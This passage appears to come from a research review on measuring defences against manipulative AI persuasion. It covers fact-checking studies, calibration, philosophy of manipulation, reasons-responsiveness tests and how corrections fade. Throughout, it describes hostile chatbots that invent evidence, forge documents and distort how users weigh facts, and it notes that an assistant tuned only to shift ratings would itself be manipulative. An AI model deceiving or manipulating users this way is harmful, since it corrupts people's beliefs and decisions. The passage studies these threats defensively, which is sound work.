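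Added doubt is a bad side effect because people already lean towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, so they tell the two apart much better than the usual worries imply. But they erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Their ratings of true news were 0.32 standard deviations further from "accurate" than their ratings of false news were from "inaccurate".

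An assistant can confirm true claims as well as debunk false ones. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), fact-checks that confirm a true claim are rare, but they can strengthen belief in accurate information. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that when AI fact-checkers labelled headlines correctly, both liberals and conservatives trusted the true ones more and the false ones less.

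This depends on the assistant recognising true claims, which early chatbots were bad at. In a 2024 experiment that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90 per cent of false political headlines but only 15 per cent of true ones. It was unsure about 65 per cent of the true headlines and called the other 20 per cent false. Current models are far more capable, but anyone testing a defence should still report accuracy on true and false claims separately.

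Reliance on an assistant can also push users the other way. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news 21 percentage points more accurately while an AI was helping them. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy just after a session had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fakes. Accuracy measured before the sessions had not changed significantly, so the drop may have been a temporary lapse in vigilance. Either way, tests given only while the assistant is available partly measure its help as well as the user's own discernment.

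### Confidence in proportion to the evidence

Discernment scores measure whether a user ranks claims correctly, but not whether the user has given a particular piece of evidence the right weight. There is some reason to think that people respond to evidence in these conversations. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues halved the length of the AI's replies, and in another version replaced the dialogue with one tailored message. The AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as well in both versions, but was less effective when it had to argue without facts. These results support the view that the evidence caused most of the change in belief, but they don't show that people changed their beliefs by the right amount.

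To determine how confident participants should be, researchers could invent cases in which they know how strong the evidence is. Suppose participants learn that 30% of funds of a certain type lose money, and that a particular warning sign appears in 60% of the losers and 20% of the rest. A fund with the sign then has a 56% chance of losing money (0.18/(0.18 + 0.14)). An attacker shows participants a forged auditor's letter that raises their estimate to 90%, and the assistant exposes the forgery.

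The evidence now supports 56 again. A participant who drops to 30 has disregarded the genuine warning sign as well as the forged letter. If this fund happens to do well, that participant gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.31. Over many such funds, the proportionate answer of 56 scores better, averaging 0.25 against 0.32. Researchers could use such tasks to test whether a defence removes only the influence of the false evidence or that of true evidence too.

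### Learning that a belief came from manipulation

A user can discard a forged letter, but it is harder to say what they should do when an attack has affected how they weighed genuine evidence, for example by frightening or flattering them. Learning that this has happened gives them *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about the quality of one's own evidence or reasoning.

*You just believe that because* (White 2010) distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. White's memory that a friend's baby is named Owen both causes and justifies White's belief that the baby is a boy. Flattery, like many ordinary influences, can cause a belief without justifying it. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes Fred, whose parents chose their neighbourhood by tossing a coin, and who would have had quite different politics if they had settled in a more conservative one.

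Philosophers disagree about whether Fred should become less confident. Schechter, who discusses the same question, reports that Elga rejects the seemingly obvious answer that he should. If every accidental influence undermined a belief, hardly any belief would survive. At the other extreme, Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief may count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that someone who learns they were hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should surely start to doubt it.

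White thinks such discoveries are worrying only because they reveal disagreement, for example that equally able people with a different education reach a different view. Vavova disagrees, and hostile AI supports Vavova's view. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. The same would be true if a chatbot persuaded all its users.

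In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment where you read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and the evidence that they do seems overwhelming. The researchers then tell you that they secretly primed half the participants to read the data that way, and that they can't disclose which half you were in. You can't answer, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so I must have been in the other half," because that relies on the belief in question. Vavova's principle is that people should revise their confidence to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken, where independent means setting aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. David Christensen has defended similar principles. A standard example is a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel, and then learns that thin air may have impaired their thinking.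 Even if the sum was right, checking it again shouldn't reassure the pilot, because the same impairment could affect the check. Some philosophers would still let the pilot stay confident, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what counts as independent.

Vavova says that no general rule can fix how far to revise. A rough calculation is possible when the numbers are known. Let *m* be the chance that manipulation distorted your reading of the evidence, *e* the credence you should have if it did not, and *b* the credence you should have if you set that reading aside. Then your new credence should be

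(1 − *m*)*e* + *mb*.

Say the data raised your confidence from 40 to 80 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you were primed, your confidence should drop to 60 per cent. It should probably go lower, because being convinced is itself a sign of having been primed. If priming convinced everyone and the data alone convinced only half of the people who weren't primed, then two-thirds of the convinced people were primed, and your confidence should be about 53 per cent.

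The size of *m* matters a good deal for the warnings an assistant gives. Vavova distinguishes the bare possibility of error from evidence that it is probable, and the warning "AI systems can manipulate people" establishes only the possibility. Even an alert about a specific conversation may be weak evidence. Suppose one conversation in ten is manipulative, and a detector flags 70 per cent of those and 20 per cent of honest ones. Only 28 per cent of flagged conversations are then manipulative, and a user whose confidence is 80 should fall to about 69. DISARM's disclosures were far more reliable than this detector, yet people's confidence in their answers rose as much with the disclosures as without them.

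This formula never takes the user below the credence they would have had without the suspect evidence. Sometimes they should go lower, because of what the attack suggests about the claim. If dishonest brokers recommend bad funds four times as often as good ones, a fund that had an even chance of being good has only a 20% chance once a dishonest broker recommends it. An AI that cites invented laboratory findings for chemtrails may be doing so because it has no real ones to cite. This is a modest reason for the participant to finish below 49, though a model instructed to argue for a claim may invent evidence even when good evidence exists.

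It would be a mistake to habitually believe the opposite of whatever an attacker says, because an attacker who knew about the habit could exploit it by endorsing the truth. *I can't believe I'm stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) considers a related problem about one's own mind. Someone who learns that their judgement on a subject is merely unreliable should become less confident. If they learn that it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it tends to be wrong, the only stable response is to suspend judgement, because switching sides would give them another opinion formed by the same bad judgement.

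### Questions of value

Researchers can't calculate a Brier score for the view that lower taxes are worth poorer services, because there is no agreed outcome to compare it with. They can score some of the factual beliefs behind such a view. Suppose a chatbot turns a user against a carbon tax by claiming that it would cost the average household £4,000 a year, when the official estimate is £300. An assistant can correct the figure, and a researcher can check whether the user's estimate is now close to £300. How much £300 a year matters compared with a cooler climate is up to the user.

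But the attack may have changed how the user weighs the figures without changing the figures they believe, for instance by making them angry at people who would benefit. The user's factual beliefs could then all be accurate while the attack kept its full effect. Some philosophers hold that people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions, depending on their standards. Vavova notes that even on that view, a person can violate their own standards through bias or wishful thinking. So an assistant could still ask whether the user would accept the same argument from the other side, but this only tests consistency, and a user who applies bigoted standards consistently would pass.

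Even many factual questions have no answer key yet. Nobody can score a forecast of next year's inflation until next year, and a fact-checker's verdict on an unfolding scandal may be wrong. Whoever writes the key also gains a good deal of power over what counts as a successful defence.

### Repairing harm or improving the user

Under a standard based on accuracy, an assistant gets credit for changes unrelated to the attack. Suppose a user has opinions on ten false claims, and an attack raises their credence in one of them from 20% to 80%. The assistant leaves that belief alone but lowers the user's credence in each of the other nine from 50% to 30%. The user's average Brier score improves from 0.229 before the attack to 0.145, even though their credence in the attacked claim is still 80%.

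An attack can itself improve the user's accuracy score. If an AI invents evidence for a true claim and raises the user's confidence in it from 40% to 80%, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.04. Judged by accuracy alone, there is nothing to repair. It is better to measure how well the user's confidence fits the evidence, because that confidence now rests on evidence that does not exist, and the user would have been equally convinced of a false claim.

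The assistant can't pad its results if the evaluation scores only the claims that the attack targeted or was likely to affect, and compares the result with that of an unattacked group. This doesn't settle whether the assistant should be improving people's opinions at all. *Countering Misinformation* argues that "boosts", interventions that build a person's skills, raise few ethical problems because people are free to ignore them. A user who asks for help in judging medical claims has agreed to be corrected, but one who asked only for protection from scams hasn't agreed to have the assistant work through their views on diet and immigration.

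Even when the user consents, an assistant that chooses the evidence can make the user's confidence fit a biased selection. To check for this, researchers could ask someone who doesn't know the assistant's conclusion to gather evidence independently, then have a separate group rate the claim from that evidence alone. A large gap between the group's ratings and the defended user's would be a reason to look at what the assistant left out.

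## Restoring the way the user reasons

A user's confidence can fit the evidence because they have weighed it, or because they believe whatever their assistant tells them. If the correction took the chemtrails participant from 99 to 10, either could be the reason. Under the last of the five standards, a defence succeeds if the user's belief rests on their own working ability to weigh reasons. The rating may be 10, 40 or even 60, so long as the user would still be persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. Philosophers call this disposition *reasons-responsiveness*.

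The standard also works for questions with no known correct answer, because it concerns how people reach a belief. Two users can both weigh a carbon tax properly and reach opposite conclusions.

### What manipulation damages

Each of the main accounts of manipulation implies a different repair. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold, the repair is to reveal it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, points out that on their view a target who uncovers the influence has not been manipulated at all. A successful warning would then be a complete repair by definition.

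Klenk thinks this is wrong, because people can see an influence clearly and still give way to it. One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they have appeared and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The DISARM participants who still planned to take advice from an AI they knew to be manipulative may have been in a similar position.

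Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator moves away from their ideal settings. Ideally, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones, desires match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions suit the facts. Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful mostly through insinuation rather than outright lies, and Othello starts to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence.

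On Noggle's account, correcting false claims may not be enough. A chatbot that keeps returning to one vivid crime can make a user give that crime too much weight when judging an immigration bill, even if every detail is accurate. Repairing this means helping the user give each fact its proper weight again. Noggle admits that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about which emotions a situation calls for.

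According to Klenk, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reason for it. Klenk originally called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. The account describes the manipulator and, as Klenk notes, leaves open what it is to be manipulated. We therefore can't use it to judge when a user has recovered, but it does limit how we can defend users without manipulating them. Suppose a company trains its assistant only to bring users' ratings back down, using whatever messages work. The company doesn't care whether those messages give users reasons, so the defence is manipulative in Klenk's sense even when it leads people to the truth.

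A theory of moral responsibility gives a better idea of what recovery would look like. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza require that the process that produced an action, which they call its "mechanism", be the person's own and respond to reasons. They start with a weak version, which requires only that some possible reason would have led the person to act differently. A user who would give up the chemtrails theory only if every airline pilot confessed would meet this requirement. They go on to require *moderate* responsiveness, which means that the person recognises reasons in a pattern others can understand and can act on at least some of them.

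Other philosophers have extended the theory to belief. Its focus on the actual process is useful here because people reason better about some things than others. A user may understand why the chemtrails laboratory findings were worthless and still fall for the next investment pitch. Another may be good at spotting false news but hold one belief out of loyalty to a chatbot. Repairing the reasoning behind one belief therefore differs from building general skill and needs different tests. Unless the attack has damaged the user's judgement more widely, a defence only needs to repair the reasoning behind the belief it targeted.

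### Comparing strong and weak arguments

The most direct test is to give people good and bad arguments and see whether they can tell the difference:

1. Write four short arguments of similar length and tone: a strong and a weak one for the claim, and a strong and a weak one against it.
2. Ask people who know the subject, but not which side the attacker took, to check which arguments are strong.
3. After the attack and the defence, have each participant rate the claim, read one argument chosen at random and rate the claim again.
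4. Do the same with people who met no attack, and with people who met the attack but had no defence.

Here are some invented results for a claim the attacker promoted. Each figure is the average number of points people moved in the direction of the argument.

| Group | Strong for | Weak for | Strong against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Attack, no defence | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
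| Attack, then an assistant that explains the faulty evidence | 11 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Attack, then an assistant that insists the claim is false | 3 | 1 | 14 | 11 |

A group's sensitivity to the quality of an argument can be measured by subtracting the effect of the weak argument on each side from that of the strong one, then averaging the two differences. This sensitivity is 9 points for people who were not exposed to the attack and 3 for those who were exposed to it without a defence. The explaining assistant raises it to 7.5, but with the insisting assistant it stays low, at 2.5.

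The table also shows which side people favour. Undefended people moved an average of 12.5 points after reading arguments for the claim and 2.5 after reading arguments against it, a lean of 10 points towards the attacker. Users defended by the insisting assistant lean 10.5 points the other way. They accept almost anything said against the claim, just as they previously accepted almost anything said for it. If both defended groups rated the claim at 40 before reading an argument, a test of belief alone would score the two defences the same.

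Researchers would need about 430 people per argument, or 1,700 per group, to show that the explaining assistant had restored sensitivity to within 3 points of the unattacked group's. This assumes that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points and that the repair is perfect. Giving everyone all four arguments would require fewer people, but the earlier arguments would affect how people read the later ones.

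Measuring changes in belief in percentage points can also mislead near the ends of the scale. An argument that triples the odds of a claim should move someone from 50% to 75%, but someone at 10% only to 25%. An equally strong argument against the claim should move the person at 10% down to about 4%. A defended user who starts low could therefore seem too slow to change their mind even when they respond correctly, so researchers should convert the ratings to odds before comparing groups that start in different places.

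### Withdrawing a premise

Another test is to discredit one of the user's reasons for a belief. Suppose an AI has recommended a new fund to a user, saying correctly that their current fund charges high fees, but falsely that the new one has beaten the market for ten years. The user is 70 per cent confident that the new fund is better. A researcher shows them that the ten-year record was made up, checks that they accept this, and asks again how confident they are.

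To know how far the users' belief should fall, the researcher needs a comparison group that hears the same pitch without the invented record and learns that the adviser is dishonest. If that group averages 50, good reasoning would bring the users down to about 50. A fall to 20 suggests that they are also discarding the true information about fees. If the users stay at 70, they may have found other support for the belief, or the belief may no longer depend on reasons.

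A useful control is to discredit an irrelevant claim for some participants, such as the year the fund's manager left university. If their confidence falls as far as that of participants who saw a relevant claim discredited, people are reacting to being corrected rather than to losing a reason. Researchers should also compare the result with how people respond to ordinary retractions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which retracted claims kept influencing people's reasoning, so some failure to adjust is normal.

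The same test works on the assistant's claims. Suppose the assistant said regulators were investigating the fund, and this turns out to be a mistake. Users who had lowered their confidence for that reason should raise it again. If they don't, the defence has replaced one poorly supported belief with another. To avoid telling participants new lies, researchers can use the assistant's real errors or present the case as hypothetical.

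### Asking for reasons and tracing them

When a belief doesn't change, researchers can ask the user why they hold it. They then look for each reason in the transcripts and record whether it came from the attacker, the assistant or somewhere else. Whoever does this should not know which group the user was in. A reason that came from the attacker may still be a good one, as with the fund's fees, so researchers must also check whether it is true and relevant.

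Researchers could look for the kind of damage Noggle describes by asking people to rank a list of true facts by importance. If attacked users put the vivid crime at the top and unattacked users put it near the bottom, the attack has changed what the first group attends to, even though both groups know the same facts.

This method is limited because people often give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, like the shoppers who praised the fabric of identical stockings. A list of reasons may therefore show only how a user can defend a belief, not what the belief depends on. Adding premise withdrawal helps test the listed reasons. If a user gives three reasons, accepts that all three are false and remains just as confident, those reasons were not supporting the belief.

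### New topics without the assistant

To measure general skill, researchers have to turn the assistant off and give people claims they have not seen. Rani and colleagues did this with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new pairs alone. The chatbot used GPT-4o and a web search, and argued for the correct answer whenever the participant was wrong.

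The AI persuaded people who started with the wrong answer to change it in 81 per cent of conversations. Those changes account for the 21-point gain in accuracy with AI help. The 15.3-point fall in unaided accuracy was on the new pairs and came almost entirely from fabricated items. Accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

It is less clear whether people lost a lasting skill. Before using the chatbot in each session, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The uncertainty range is from a loss of 15 points to a gain of about 2, so the data fit a serious loss or none, but not much learning. The larger decline came at the end of each session, when people may have been tired or still expecting the chatbot to do the checking. No group did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't show that the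 chatbot caused either decline.

The design also rewarded agreement with the chatbot. Rani and colleagues began with 55 items and removed the six that the system had classified wrongly, so participants who simply deferred to it would have done very well. A test of whether people weigh the chatbot's reasons would need some cases where it argues for the wrong answer.

Asking users whether they have learnt anything is a poor substitute for testing them. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical of the chatbot and gained confidence in it. One of them first denied that it had taught them anything, then credited it with teaching them to cross-check sources. Over the same month, the group's unaided accuracy after sessions was falling. These categories are rather loose. The paper quotes another participant's description of being "fairly passive" as an example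 of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the chatbot's conversational strategy may matter. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (0.29). The second correlation barely reached statistical significance, and Rani and colleagues examined up to 21 strategies, so about one would be expected to reach that threshold by chance. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers would be a much better test.

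### Intellectual humility

Another experiment used AI to try to improve people's attitude to their own opinions, without discussing any particular claim. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, studied *intellectual humility*, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a 12-minute conversation about it with GPT-4.1 or an equally long chat about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

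The humility conversation had three four-minute stages. Participants explained the idea in their own words, applied it to scenarios and then came up with examples of their own. The AI kept its replies to about 20 to 40 words and ended each with one open question.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with six statements on a seven-point scale. Average scores rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the other, a difference of 0.19. The difference was the same 14 days later, when 346 people had completed all three surveys. Most people showed no reliable change, however. Immediately after the conversation, 14.5 per cent of the humility group had improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of the other group.

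The scale records how people describe themselves, using statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." After spending 12 minutes discussing why this is good, someone might agree more strongly without doing it any more often. The follow-up makes it less likely that a passing wish to please explains the answers, but people could still remember which answer was the admirable one. Mahjabin and Baten did not measure behaviour, which they explain is hard because a person who responds politely to disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict.

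The scale has a more serious gap for judging a defence. All six statements are about being open to other views or to being wrong, and none is about keeping a belief in the face of a bad argument. A user who readily accepts that their beliefs may be wrong might be easier to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists making people doubt their own judgement, so that they rely on the manipulator's advice, as a manipulative tactic. Such an attack could raise a user's humility score. Researchers could check for this by giving both groups the strong and weak arguments described above. If the conversation had improved people's reasoning, they would respond more to the strong arguments without responding more to the weak ones.

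### A chatbot that asks about doubts

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that used *street epistemology*, a gentler way of changing minds. In this style of conversation, one person asks another how they came to a belief and how reliable that method was, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then for their doubts about it. It offered no facts of its own, which gave it little opportunity to make things up.

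The survey had 2,036 American participants. Those in the conspiracy part focused on a theory they had rated at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some talked to the chatbot, some wrote down their doubts and some wrote down the reasons for their belief. Another group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary food belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated their belief again immediately afterwards.

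Average belief fell in all four groups, with no significant differences between them. The chatbot did no better than a blank text box, and even people who had listed reasons *for* a conspiracy theory became less sure of it, perhaps because they noticed how weak their reasons were. But no group rated a belief twice without reflecting in between, and the researchers had selected people for their high ratings, so some of the fall was probably regression to the mean.

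The food result matters most for a defence. If reflection lowers confidence in mundane beliefs about as much as in conspiracy theories, a lower rating doesn't show that people are reasoning better about the evidence. Meyer and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could use such a chatbot to weaken true beliefs. They measured how strongly people hold a belief, but not whether they would respond to a good argument for it.

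The chatbot also seems to have worked least well on the people it would be most useful to reach. None of the exercises produced a significant change among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second group was reporting how sure they were of being right.

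### Good reasoning from a planted falsehood

One objection to this standard is that a user can reason well and still believe the attacker's lie. Suppose an AI shows a voter a skilfully forged letter in which the mayor agrees to sell a public park to a friend. The voter checks the letterhead, compares the date with council records and concludes that the mayor is probably corrupt. The voter could still pass every test described so far, because they would respond sensibly to strong and weak arguments and would change their mind if someone exposed the forgery.

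Whether this counts as damaged reasoning depends on what a reason is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, but accounts like this face a difficulty because there are several notions of a reason. If reasons are facts about the world, the forgery has left the voter responding to a reason that doesn't exist. If they are whatever the voter has good grounds to believe, the voter's reasoning is faultless, so there is no damage to repair and an assistant that did nothing would pass.

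Defenders of the standard can correctly reply that a lie is less dangerous if the person who believes it would give it up on seeing the evidence. But that person may not see the evidence before the election. So when an attack works by supplying false information, the assistant has to correct that information as well as protect the user's reasoning.

### Reasoning well only with the assistant

The other serious objection is that the reasoning may not be the user's own. Someone might weigh arguments very well while their assistant points out the flaws, but badly without it. Such reasoning seems to fail Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism belong to the person, since much of the process that responds to reasons is in the assistant.

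A gap between a user's aided and unaided performance may just mean that the help is good. It is reasonable for an accountant to use a spreadsheet, or for a user who can't judge a medical study to ask someone who can. It is more worrying if the user performs worse unaided than they would have if they had never had an assistant. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone. To look for this kind of loss, researchers need a group that does the same tasks over the same period without help, and Rani and colleagues' own experiment had no such group.

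Such a loss matters more if the assistant may not be there when the user needs it. A fraudster may call while the user's computer is off, or imitate the assistant. The user also has to be able to judge the assistant. Someone who can't assess an argument without its help has no independent way of noticing when it is wrong, or when its maker has started to favour certain products or politicians.

An assistant could try to prevent this by asking questions instead of giving answers, but if the correlations Rani and colleagues found are real, users would make more mistakes while they were learning. That may be acceptable when someone is reading the news, but when they are about to transfer their savings to a stranger, the assistant should tell them directly that it looks like a fraud, and why.

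## Effects that return or appear later

Most of the experiments described so far measured their results within minutes of the defence, which is too soon to know whether the defence worked. People forget corrections as well as lies, and if they forget the correction first, the attacker's influence comes back.

Suppose an attack raises a user's confidence in a false claim by 14 points, and the user's assistant lowers it by 14 points the same afternoon. A month later, with no further persuasion from either side, 40 per cent of the attack's effect remains but only 20 per cent of the defence's. The attack still adds 5.6 points, while the defence subtracts only 2.8. The user's confidence in the claim is therefore 2.8 points higher than it would have been without the attack.

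In general, if an attack moves a user by *A* points and the defence moves them back by *D*, the residue at time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *A* × *a*(*t*) − *D* × *b*(*t*),

where *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) are the fractions of each effect that remain. A test on the day measures *A* and *D* but not how quickly either fades. If 20 per cent of the attack and 40 per cent of the defence remained after a month, the user would overshoot by 2.8 points instead.

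Here is the original example over six months, assuming that each effect keeps shrinking at the same monthly rate:

| Time since the defence | Left of the attack | Left of the defence | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| One week | 11.3 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| One month | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Two months | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Six months | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The remaining effect peaks at nearly 3 points after three or four weeks. Researchers who tested people only on the first day and six months later would miss this peak, even if an election had taken place in between.

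### Five kinds of lasting influence

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of influence that outlast a correction, and each needs its own measurement. Suppose a chatbot invents a story that a candidate took a bribe from a road builder, and the user's assistant corrects it.

| Name | What happens | In the bribery case |
|---|---|---|
| Continued influence | People still use retracted information when they reason | The user cites the bribe to explain why the candidate voted for a new road |
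| Belief perseverance | A wider belief survives the loss of the evidence that produced it | The user still thinks politicians who back road schemes are usually corrupt |
| Return to a corrected belief | Belief falls after the correction and then rises again | A month later, the user says the bribe probably happened |
| Attitude that outlasts a corrected fact | People accept the correction but keep the feeling | The user knows there was no bribe but likes the candidate less |
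| Sleeper effect | A message gains influence with time, as the reason to distrust it fades | The user remembers the story but not that it came from a hostile chatbot |

In the best-known experiment on continued influence, a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of short reports on a warehouse fire. One report said a cupboard had held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many people still mentioned the paint or gas when asked questions such as what had caused the thick smoke. This can happen even when people remember the retraction, according to *Misinformation and Its Correction*. A user might therefore rate the corrected claim at 0 and still rely on it, so researchers need to ask questions that the claim would help to answer.

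*Enhancing misinformation correction* treats belief perseverance as a separate bias with its own standard experiment. In a version published in 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had made the cases up. People still believed in the connection they had read about, particularly if they had written an explanation of it. Similarly, if a chatbot gets users to put its argument in their own words, they may be more likely to keep believing it after it has been discredited.

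*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept affecting people's attitudes after a correction had successfully discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these lingering effects "belief echoes".

In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler found that people who heard something good about a politician and then saw it discredited viewed the politician less favourably than if they had never heard it. They called this a "punishment effect". So a defence might leave some of the damage from a smear but overcorrect for false praise, and the politician would lose support in both cases.

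### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers a film called *The Battle of Britain*. On some questions, the film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. This delayed increase in persuasion is called the sleeper effect. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* describes it as an anomaly, because researchers had expected persuasion to weaken with time. To explain it, Hovland proposed that people who distrust a source forget the source sooner than the message.

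*Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reports seven attempts to reproduce the effect, with 656 people in total, all of which failed. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes 16 later experiments on when the effect occurs. It appeared reliably when people paid attention to the arguments, learned only afterwards that the message was untrustworthy, and then immediately rated how much they trusted the source.

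Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the warning act like two separate communications with opposite effects. If the two start out about equally strong and the warning fades faster, the message's influence returns, as in the example of the two 14-point effects.

These conditions are worryingly close to those of a typical defence. An assistant often steps in after the attacker has made its case, and it may warn mostly about the attacker's motives. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the same worry about "disputed" labels on false news, since a reader may see the story again without the label. Nobody has checked whether the protection from DISARM's disclosures lasted a month.

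### Forgetting the correction

The clearest evidence on how corrected beliefs return comes from *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, by Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues. Their 612 participants rated 16 false claims (for example, that mercury in vaccines can cause harm) and 16 true ones. About two-thirds of the participants then read a short explanation of why each claim was true or false, while the rest, a control group, did not. Everyone rated the claims again straight away and a month later.

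Immediately after reading the corrections, participants believed 11.7 per cent of the false claims. A month later they believed 27.4 per cent. They might have forgotten the corrections, or remembered them but found them less convincing. To separate these explanations, the researchers also asked participants whether each claim had been presented as true or false.

People believed the claim despite remembering the correction in 7.0 per cent of cases at first and 6.2 per cent after a month. Cases in which they believed the claim and thought the researchers had called it true rose from 4.1 to 15.6 per cent. Most of the renewed belief therefore came from forgetting the correction, which suggests that a reminder might help more than a better argument.

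Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each person's return with an index,

*b* = (*d* − *i*) / (*p* − *i*),

where *p* is the rating before the correction, *i* the rating immediately after it and *d* the delayed rating. A score of 0 means that the correction has kept its full effect, and 1 that belief is back where it was.

The index does not show how much of the attack's effect remains. Suppose the chemtrails participant, who was at 49 before the attack, 99 after it and 10 after the correction, is at 46 a month later. The index is (46 − 10)/(99 − 10), or 0.40, so 40 per cent of the correction's effect has apparently gone. But 46 is still slightly below the starting point of 49. Only a comparison with people who were not attacked could show whether the attack still has any effect.

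The false claims in this study were also common myths that many participants already half-believed. Someone who first heard a lie from a chatbot an hour ago may believe it less firmly, and that belief could fade faster than the effect of the correction.

### How much survives a correction

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, disagree about how completely corrections work. Most of those experiments measured beliefs soon after the correction.

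*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that corrections reduced the effect of misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but that an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations persisted. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies, with about as many participants in total as *Debunking*, and found a much smaller remaining effect. The average correlation was −0.05, which is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and was only just statistically significant.

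Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. A chatbot that a user trusts and talks to every day could easily meet all three conditions. The small average effect that remains after a correction may therefore understate how much remains after persuasion by a hostile AI.

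Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had both worked on the 2017 paper, published a less encouraging meta-analysis in 2023. They reported that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, or 0.11 after they corrected coding mistakes, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, showed that this average combined two different quantities: how much a correction reduced belief, counted as positive, and how much false belief persisted, counted as negative. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5. Counting the 5 pounds lost as positive and the 5 pounds not lost as negative gives an average of zero, even though the diet had an effect.

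The four-group design makes the problem easy to see. If an attack has an effect of *A* and leaves a residue of *R* after the correction, the correction removed *A* − *R*. Averaging that with −*R* gives

[(*A* − *R*) − *R*] / 2 = *A*/2 − *R*,

which is zero when *R* is half of *A*. An average of zero therefore means that corrections remove half of the effect, rather than none of it.

Simmons separately estimated how much corrections reduced belief and how much of the original effect persisted. Corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations persisted. At face value, corrections removed about 55 per cent of the effect, but Simmons advises against relying on either estimate because the underlying studies differed so much.

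Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they had used "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, not merely weakening it, so zero meant that the correction and the misinformation were equally strong. They had combined the two quantities partly because only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both.

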